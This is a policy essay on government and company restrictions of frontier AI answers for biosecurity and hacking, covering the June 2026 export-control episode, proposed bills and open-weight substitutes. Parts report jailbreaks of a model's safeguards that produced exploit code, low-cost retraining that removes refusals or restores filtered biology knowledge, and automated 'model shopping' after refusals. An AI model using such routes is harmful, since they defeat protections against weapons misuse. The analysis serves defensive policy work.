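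The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that nearly every country has joined, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient in making plastics, and countries mainly have to declare large-scale production and accept inspections. Schedule 2 falls between the two.

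Lists like these go out of date. The treaty's members did not add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after Russian agents used one in England. The Convention's central ban still covers unlisted chemicals, because it applies to any toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and they can compare the quantity at a site with the quantity its peaceful work would need. An AI company can copy the list of subjects, but it can't make the same comparison for an answer, which has no quantity to measure.

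The closest precedent for restricting answers is the dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, two virologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Under this plan, the government would give those details to people who needed them, such as health officials in countries with outbreaks.

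Officials could not create a workable system for sharing the details selectively. Nobody had settled who would hold them or who would decide on requests from foreign laboratories, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no such system could be ready soon. American law made this harder, because unless the government classified the details, the Freedom of Information Act might have required it to release them to anyone who asked. Export rules exempt research that scientists publish openly, so withholding the details could have meant that sending them to a flu laboratory abroad required a licence. Reviewers and colleagues had also already seen much of the material.

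In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. In his, Fouchier made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both were published by the end of June.

The Dutch government meanwhile told Fouchier that European rules required an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because it contained sensitive know-how. He applied under protest and got the licence within days. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed it. A district court ruled for the government in 2013, partly because it did not accept that the work was basic research, which the rules exempt. In 2015 an appeals court threw out that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

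An AI company can do some of what officials could not do in 2012. The restricted answers come from its own computers, so it can check each user and cut off access later, whereas a paper can't be recalled once it has been sent. The company still has to settle who decides which users get access, especially when they are foreigners. It may also have to deal with export law, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

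### From the letter of 12 June to the withdrawal

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

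The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with the government and tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, and the first premise of the argument for restriction did not hold for this order. Part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

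On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in its Annex A and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The company described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable stayed in place. This arrangement, in which a cabinet secretary decided by name which customers could use a general-purpose AI model, lasted a few days.

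Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it succeeds in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which makes the shutdown harder to justify because that assessment includes the old safeguards.

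Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day.

### Private letters and deemed exports

A company usually checks its product and destination against published export control lists, and applies for a licence if it needs one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review the application. In an "is informed" letter, Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the lists do not cover. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told the House hearing that the letters do not need the other departments' sign-off. None of those departments reviewed the letter to Anthropic.

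The letter's reach surprised lawyers more than the letter itself. A foreign customer of Fable types a question and gets text back, while the model stays on a server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau had treated such remote use of software as not being an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new position novel and notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

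The deemed export rule extends the problem to people inside the United States. The rule makes sense for a blueprint, since a foreign engineer who sees a controlled design in Ohio can take the knowledge home. It fits a chatbot less well because most of what the model could write does not exist until someone asks for it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the bureau has said potential access alone does not count as releasing information.

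Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking ability, but they found no precedent for using that power against every foreigner in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a court may never rule on this use of the power now that Commerce has lifted the controls.

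These events all concerned hacking. Nobody in the government publicly alleged that Fable had helped anyone with a pathogen or a poison, and the model was restored in July with the same biology filter it had in June. The episode shows that officials can take a frontier model away from its users within hours, but it provides no evidence about whether biological danger justifies doing so.

A biological case might have been easier to defend in law. Just Security explains that Commerce can also send these letters about activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction, which fits a pathogen better than a software bug. Export control lists already cover some unpublished know-how for producing dangerous germs and chemicals, so a particular answer might count as controlled technology even if the model does not. But a rule based on citizenship would be poorly suited to the biological threat, because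 it would stop a British vaccine researcher but not an American with access to a laboratory who wanted to cause harm.

### The government's part in biology access

Anthropic described its biology programme in only a few sentences when it announced the partnership with the US government in August. It did not say which department was involved, what that department checked, or whether the department could reject applicants.

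Under the partnership, officials might have advised on the rules and left the decisions to the company. They might check names against intelligence files, much as the FBI does for select agents, or they might approve each organisation, as Lutnick did with Annex A. Approving each organisation would be government licensing of users in biology, and the public record doesn't rule it out.

An applicant's rights depend on whether the company or the government makes the decision. If a company rejects a scientist, the scientist has little recourse, since a business can mostly choose its customers. If a federal agency decides, the scientist can reasonably expect an explanation and an appeal, as under the select-agent rules. If officials object privately and the company sends the refusal, the scientist would get neither an explanation nor an appeal.

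When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both. It agreed to tell the agencies about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them read its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government tests. These promises cover more than hacking, and biology presumably counts as relevant to national security.

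Anthropic named the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies as its partners in that work. That is a sensible group for a policy on hacking, but a policy on biology would also benefit from including the people who run the select-agent programme, who have two decades of experience in approving scientists.

### A framework that is voluntary on paper

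The letters added to a newer system that began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the agencies then had to design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Developers could give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early use.

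Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the same section nevertheless creates what a mandatory system would need, a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous. A Just Security analysis argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit without a basis in statute.

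On 26 June, the day of the Annex A letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had been planning an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. Kessler said at the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

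Critics on both sides of American politics call the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the order actually set up an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes it in nearly the same way. Both are right about June and July. It is harder to tell whether officials would still punish a developer that declined to take part, because outsiders cannot read the rules.

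The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in an article for the legal publication Lawfare titled *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for biology because the UK AI Security Institute has done some of the best public testing of biological safeguards. It is also unclear whether the framework covers biology at all, since the test the order describes measures only hacking. A model that is weak at hacking but excellent at virology could in principle pass.

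In late September the White House added to the arrangement with an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented them as evidence of a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors with biology backgrounds could check some of the judgements that companies now make about their own models.

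### Three bills

Congress has passed no law on government approval of AI models or their users. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

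| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit how fast abilities grow |

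MONITOR comes closest to turning current practice into law. SAFE AI goes further than the other bills because its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. It is also the only bill with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of it would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Anthropic took 13 months to go from Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its stronger weapons safeguards, to Fable 5.

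The July version of FRONTIER is the most useful for judging the June episode, although Trahan has since revised the bill. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer under an emergency order could demand a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would get a copy of every order. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

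That version would also have made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so an official could not have used a private letter on those grounds. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could probably cite that too.

The three bills concern models, and Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in them about which scientists may use a restricted model. Passing all three might therefore still leave vetting in biology to companies and their unnamed government partners. However, a regulator with the power to refuse a release could make proper vetting a condition of approval.

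### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but developers do not need approval before release, and nobody vets users on their behalf. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems (products built on a model) but not for the models themselves. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report a jailbreak that exposed dangerous biology before anyone came to harm.

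Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute, which works with developers' agreement and has no legal power to stop a release. LawAI (2026) reports that Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute. China has required public chatbots to register with the authorities since 2023, which makes it the clearest case of approval before release. Its checks focus on what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics, and do not decide which virologists may get an answer.

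No other government appears to have created an equivalent of the US list in Annex A, so the United States has no foreign example to copy or compare it with.

### Should officials decide?

One argument for having the government decide who gets dangerous answers is that voters can remove a government but not a company's safety team. Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE AI, said when the outline came out in November that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, worries that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategic technology while their commercial incentives conflict with that role. Anthropic accepts much of this. On the day of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process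 that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

Officials may also know more than AI companies do. An intelligence agency might know whether the country behind the chikungunya research has a weapons programme, and could perhaps tell a company to refuse an applicant without explaining why.

The more practical argument for government approval is consistency. A group studying snake venom now has to satisfy OpenAI and Anthropic separately, and the two may disagree. If one rejects a dangerous applicant, the other may never find out. A single government check would save honest scientists time and make it harder for dangerous applicants to try one company after another. It would also keep careful companies from losing customers to lax ones.

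The American record so far does little to support this case because so much of it is secret. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Officials should not publish classified tests or say which applicants they suspect. But the select-agent programme, which covers Ebola and anthrax, has public rules on who qualifies, and the rules on which models need review seem no more sensitive.

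Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a fair decision from a vindictive one. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two were fighting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether the June order was motivated by safety concerns or dislike of the company. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, expects any regulatory control over access to become a political tool for whoever holds power next.

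None of this shows that the June order was a reprisal, and Conner's election story is hypothetical. Conner grants that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. The disagreement is mostly about procedure, and Conner wants any restriction to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. FRONTIER's July draft provided for court review and would have required every order to be reported to Congress, which suggests that a statute could address much of the complaint about arbitrary power.

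Free speech is a harder problem for a licensing law in the United States, where courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship in 1965, when it ruled that the censor must prove the case and that a judge must decide promptly. A list like Annex A, which a secretary can change at any time, would fall far short of that standard.

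Scientists abroad cannot count on the American constitution's speech protections. The June letter applied equally to researchers in Canada and Russia. It also affected American laboratories, where more than half of postdoctoral researchers in science hold temporary visas. The select-agent rules are much narrower, even though they govern the live germs themselves. They exclude citizens of only a few countries and require everyone else to be assessed individually.

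Commerce moved some way towards that approach within two weeks. Annex A let foreigners use Mythos if they worked for an approved organisation, so access depended more on employer than on nationality. The companies' own programmes work in roughly the same way. The change helps a Brazilian postdoc at an approved American institute, but a public health laboratory in Brazil would still need an official in Washington to add it to the list.

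## What restriction achieves when other models and tools remain open

People without company or government approval can still use open-weight models, commercial models with weaker filters, biological design tools and the published literature. The better these substitutes are, the less a restriction on Fable achieves.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones run from about four months to about ten. Epoch AI, an AI research group, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a longer gap for hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has also found longer gaps (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*; CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results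 on 17 tests.

| Reported by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
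| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The gap may look smaller on public questions because developers can train towards them. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) notes that Epoch's four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. If the gap is four to ten months, an open model would match Fable 5, released in June 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027.

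None of these figures is for biology, and the lag probably depends on the kind of help a user wants. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. In CAISI's tests, it scored 91 percent on graduate-level science questions and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93, a difference too small to show which is better. On a private test of rewriting whole programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. If biology follows the same pattern, open models can already provide most of the textbook facts but are much weaker on long, complicated projects. The premise that the help is hard to get elsewhere would then be weak for a novice who wants known information and stronger for a trained team.

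GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Its refusals matter less than the information it can provide, because people who run an open model on their own computers can remove the refusals.

### Releasing an open model with less to misuse

OpenAI had to consider the misuse of open-weight models when it released its own, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out the worst that a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing could do with the model. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology tasks. The resulting model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about level with o3 on average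 across four SecureBio tests. Other open models already scored almost as high.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even a retrained version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's High level for biological and chemical risk, so the release was consistent with its rules. But the retrained version performed nearly as well on biology as o3, which had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a written test. Anyone able to repeat the retraining has therefore had something close to that knowledge since August 2025, and nobody can withdraw it.

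OpenAI had also cut some of the biology in the training data by about half, with no clear effect on the model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stricter filter, which removed text on dual-use biology before training. The resulting models had little knowledge of the missing subjects and performed no worse on other tasks. The filter's effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

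That is less durable than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a retraining run of that length costs about $50 in computer time for a person who has suitable text and knows how to use it. The models were small by current standards, and a larger one would cost more to retrain. *DETER* (2026) describes a newer method that suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject during training so that restoring it takes more work.

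O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous text if someone supplies it, so filtering is least effective against people who already have the relevant papers.

### Design tools

Developers usually release biological design tools as open-weight models, which are small enough to modify cheaply. Some developers leave hazardous data out of training. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants.

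*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retraining could undo the exclusion of certain viruses from the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model. After less than an hour of retraining on a single advanced chip, Evo 2 handled close relatives of the viruses in the new data about as well as harmless DNA. It did much worse with more distant relatives, even after far more training. It also got better at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, with the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rising from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That is close to the result for a comparable unfiltered tool, but still poor.

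Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. In the largest models, filtering out viral data clearly weakened predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some other viruses filtering made almost no difference. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better.

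These results show that filtering is a weak barrier against someone who knows how to retrain a model, but not that a beginner could design a virus. Using such a tool well takes expertise, some of which a general-purpose model can supply. GovAI warns that coding agents can also help users remove the safeguards from open design tools. If so, restricting a general-purpose model also helps protect those safeguards, and general-purpose models and design tools are partly complements as well as substitutes.

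### Less guarded models and published papers

An attacker does not have to wait for open models to improve if another company's model will answer today. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 questions that they should not answer for the public. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent, and the best open-weight model refused 47.1 percent. Every model consistently refused the same ten questions, and at least one model answered each of the others some of the time.

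Marshall and colleagues call the resulting threat "model shopping". The platform in the chikungunya case had already automated it, sending requests to a rival's model when Claude refused them.

The researchers scored whether a model gave the requested information, not whether it was correct. Most of the permissive models were old, small or open, and a beginner may not notice their mistakes. The results for stronger models are more useful. Someone who tried four leading closed models in July would have got answers to about 60 percent of the questions. Anthropic's strict filter kept Claude Opus 4.8 from adding any answers to that total, but the user could have got all of them from the other three models.

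Which model refuses less often can also change within months. Between May and July, the refusal rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the best safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available. This conclusion depends on the open models being capable as well as permissive. An open model that answers everything but cannot plan a long project is a poor replacement for one that can.

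Models may refuse design requests less often than questions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that most of the 32 language models tested complied when asked to design toxin-like proteins. How often the designs looked dangerous depended mainly on the model's skill in biology, and its refusal rate was a poor predictor. Software judged the danger, so nobody knows whether the proteins would work.

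Published papers are the oldest substitute for a restricted model, and they already describe a great deal about known pathogens, including the ferret experiments that officials tried to keep partly secret in 2012. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, having the key paper may have cancelled the models' advantage on one task. But papers replace a model's facts much better than its troubleshooting, because a reader can't describe a failed experiment to a paper and get suggestions about what went wrong.

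### Restriction as delay

If an open model will match Fable within months, restricting Fable can only delay public access to its abilities. Much of the value of that delay depends on what defenders finish before it ends.

Suppose an open-weight model matches a restricted model D months after the restricted model's release, and a new defence, such as better screening of DNA orders, takes R months to build from the same date. Without the restriction, the public has the new abilities for R months before the defence is ready. A restriction that works perfectly shortens this period to R − D months, or to zero if the defence is ready before the open-weight model is released. The numbers in the table are all invented, with D set at six months.

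| Defence ready after (R) | Undefended period without restriction | Undefended period with restriction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 48 months | 48 months | 42 months | 12.5% |

The restriction provides six months in every row, but it covers the whole gap only in the first. The last row is realistic for some defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of an August RAND report, says the hardest measures take more than four years to build.

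The delay, D, might also be shorter than the time open models take to catch up, because a comparable commercial model with a weak filter would end it too.

A restriction can cost more than it saves if it stays in place after an equally capable open model is released. In the earlier example, a restriction prevented $300 million of expected harm a year and cost $200 million a year in lost research. If the open model arrives after six months, the restriction has by then prevented $150 million of expected harm and cost $100 million. If the developer keeps it for the full year, it still prevents only $150 million but costs $200 million. Developers should therefore review each restriction when an open model catches up, and say publicly that they have done so.

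By the time open models match a restricted model, its developer will probably have a stronger one to restrict, so the public would stay some months behind vetted researchers indefinitely. That could be useful if the vetted researchers include people who make vaccines and screening software, and if the developer tells them what the new model can do. If nobody uses the head start, the restriction only delays the misuse risk.

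### Defences that do not depend on the model

Some defences work equally well against an attacker who used Fable, an open model or a library.

| Defence | Legal position | What it can stop | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Not binding on the whole US market | Buying genetic material for a listed pathogen | Sellers that do not screen, and unfamiliar sequences |
| Checks by chemical suppliers | US sellers of listed drug-making chemicals must identify buyers and report suspicious orders | Purchases without a plausible use | Unlisted chemicals, false labels, front companies |
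| Limits on biological data | A proposal, with most data still open | Training design tools on the most sensitive data | Copies already in circulation |
| Laboratory biosafety | Binding for select agents, often a funding condition for other work | Accidents and some unauthorised work | Laboratories outside the rules |
| Outbreak surveillance | International rules require countries to report possible emergencies | Spread after a release | Warning comes after people are infected |
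| Vaccines | Governments fund them, and regulators can authorise emergency use | Illness and further spread | Months of delay for a new pathogen |

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. A 2024 US framework covered purchases by federally funded researchers, and the White House ordered its revision in 2025. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that screening requirements still do not cover the whole private market. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* calls the most significant policy development of the period.

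AI can also weaken the screening. According to ScholarPeer, researchers used open design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins that the screening tools did not reliably catch, then patched the gap. Screening also can't stop someone who already has a pathogen, as the bird flu researchers apparently did.

Supplier checks are the nearest equivalent in chemistry, where they may matter more than restricting answers. If Danzig is right, a trained chemist needs mainly written information, the kind that open models and libraries provide best. But drug traffickers already get round supplier checks, and Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through companies it controlled. A separate US programme, which made high-risk chemical plants screen staff for links to terrorism, lapsed in 2023 when Congress did not renew it.

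Limiting access to data would make it more useful to filter that data out of design tools. Maiwald and colleagues' figure of $80 applies only if the attacker can get the missing data, which is usually easy at present. Early in 2026, more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, proposes tiers of access that would reserve the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra says that biological data is open today because people collect it to make discoveries and save lives. Controls would do little about sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied. They could be more effective for unpublished measurements, though they would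 hinder the scientists who would have used them.

Surveillance and vaccines help only after a release, but unlike the other defences in the table, they also help against natural outbreaks and accidents. A government can therefore justify paying for them even if it thinks an AI-assisted attack is very unlikely. The Belfer Center considers current outbreak detection too reactive, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for using AI to improve it. Owens reports that RAND also treats preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack that a country can quickly contain is less attractive. That may deter governments more than groups that want to kill as many people as possible. Speed is still a problem. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast,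 but many people had already died by then.

### Accidents

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to people who might cause harm without intending to. Laboratory accidents are a well-documented source of harm, in weapons programmes as well as legitimate research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. AI is likely to increase the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories who have little safety training.

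The risk of accidents weakens the case companies now make for trusted access, because the honest scientists that vetting is meant to admit also cause accidents. A programme could exclude every would-be attacker and still raise the number of accidents by helping the people it admits run more ambitious experiments.

GovAI would make biosafety certification a condition of access to the riskiest biological models. Certification has a practical advantage over the other checks because an inspector can examine a laboratory's containment and training but not a scientist's purpose. But it would make access harder for small laboratories, which already struggle with the programmes' terms. GovAI's other priorities are a registry of AI-related incidents and near misses, attention from insurers and funders to safety standards, and containment rules for automated laboratories, including rules on when an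 experiment must stop.

GovAI accepts that most accidents do less damage than a successful attack would, and it describes biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence, not a replacement for measures against deliberate misuse. Nobody yet knows how many accidents AI-assisted work will add, and the registry would be a cheap way to start finding out.

### Physical controls alone, or layers?

There is a reasonable argument that physical controls make answer restrictions unnecessary. Every attacker has to work with physical materials, however good the advice. NTI still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out as a significant constraint. If controls on materials were tight enough, better know-how would hardly change an attacker's chance of success. Physical controls also keep working once open models match restricted ones. They can be less intrusive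 for legitimate researchers too, since a biologist may never notice the screening of a harmless DNA order but will immediately notice Fable's filter when asking about toxicology.

The controls are not that tight. Parts of the DNA market have no binding duty to screen, some pathogens occur in nature, and an insider may already have what an attacker needs. The argument relies on controls that governments could build but mostly have not, so it is a better reason to build them than to drop answer restrictions now.

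Several defences are needed because each one lets some attempts through. If three defences each stop half of all attempts, and they fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. According to ScholarPeer's summary, RAND recommends nine measures against attacks about ten times as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. A lone attacker may give up without information and materials, but a state programme will usually get both, so other governments have to deter it. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* also combines changes to the models with better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

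Layered defences help less when an attacker who gets past one is likely to get past the others. A state institute may have its own DNA synthesisers, a pathogen collection and scientists with real credentials, so it could pass all three defences in the example as easily as one. The one-in-eight figure is therefore too optimistic for the most capable attackers, though it may be fair for amateurs. Several of RAND's measures would also be less effective if the United States acted alone.

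RAND suggests pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since each may be unable to recognize a threat from its own data. A blocked question is almost always innocent, and so is an odd DNA order, but the same person producing both within a month would deserve a closer look. This depends on AI companies continuing to monitor biology requests, which they could do while blocking far fewer of them. It also requires companies to share records about customers who have mostly done nothing wrong, so it would need clear legal limits.

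Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urges governments to build these layers while there is still time. Physical controls are patchy, so that is the stronger position for now. It supports some restriction on answers, but not necessarily one as broad as Fable's. If Congress made DNA screening universal and regulators enforced it, each blocked question would prevent less harm than it does now, and the loss of research to the filter would be harder to justify.
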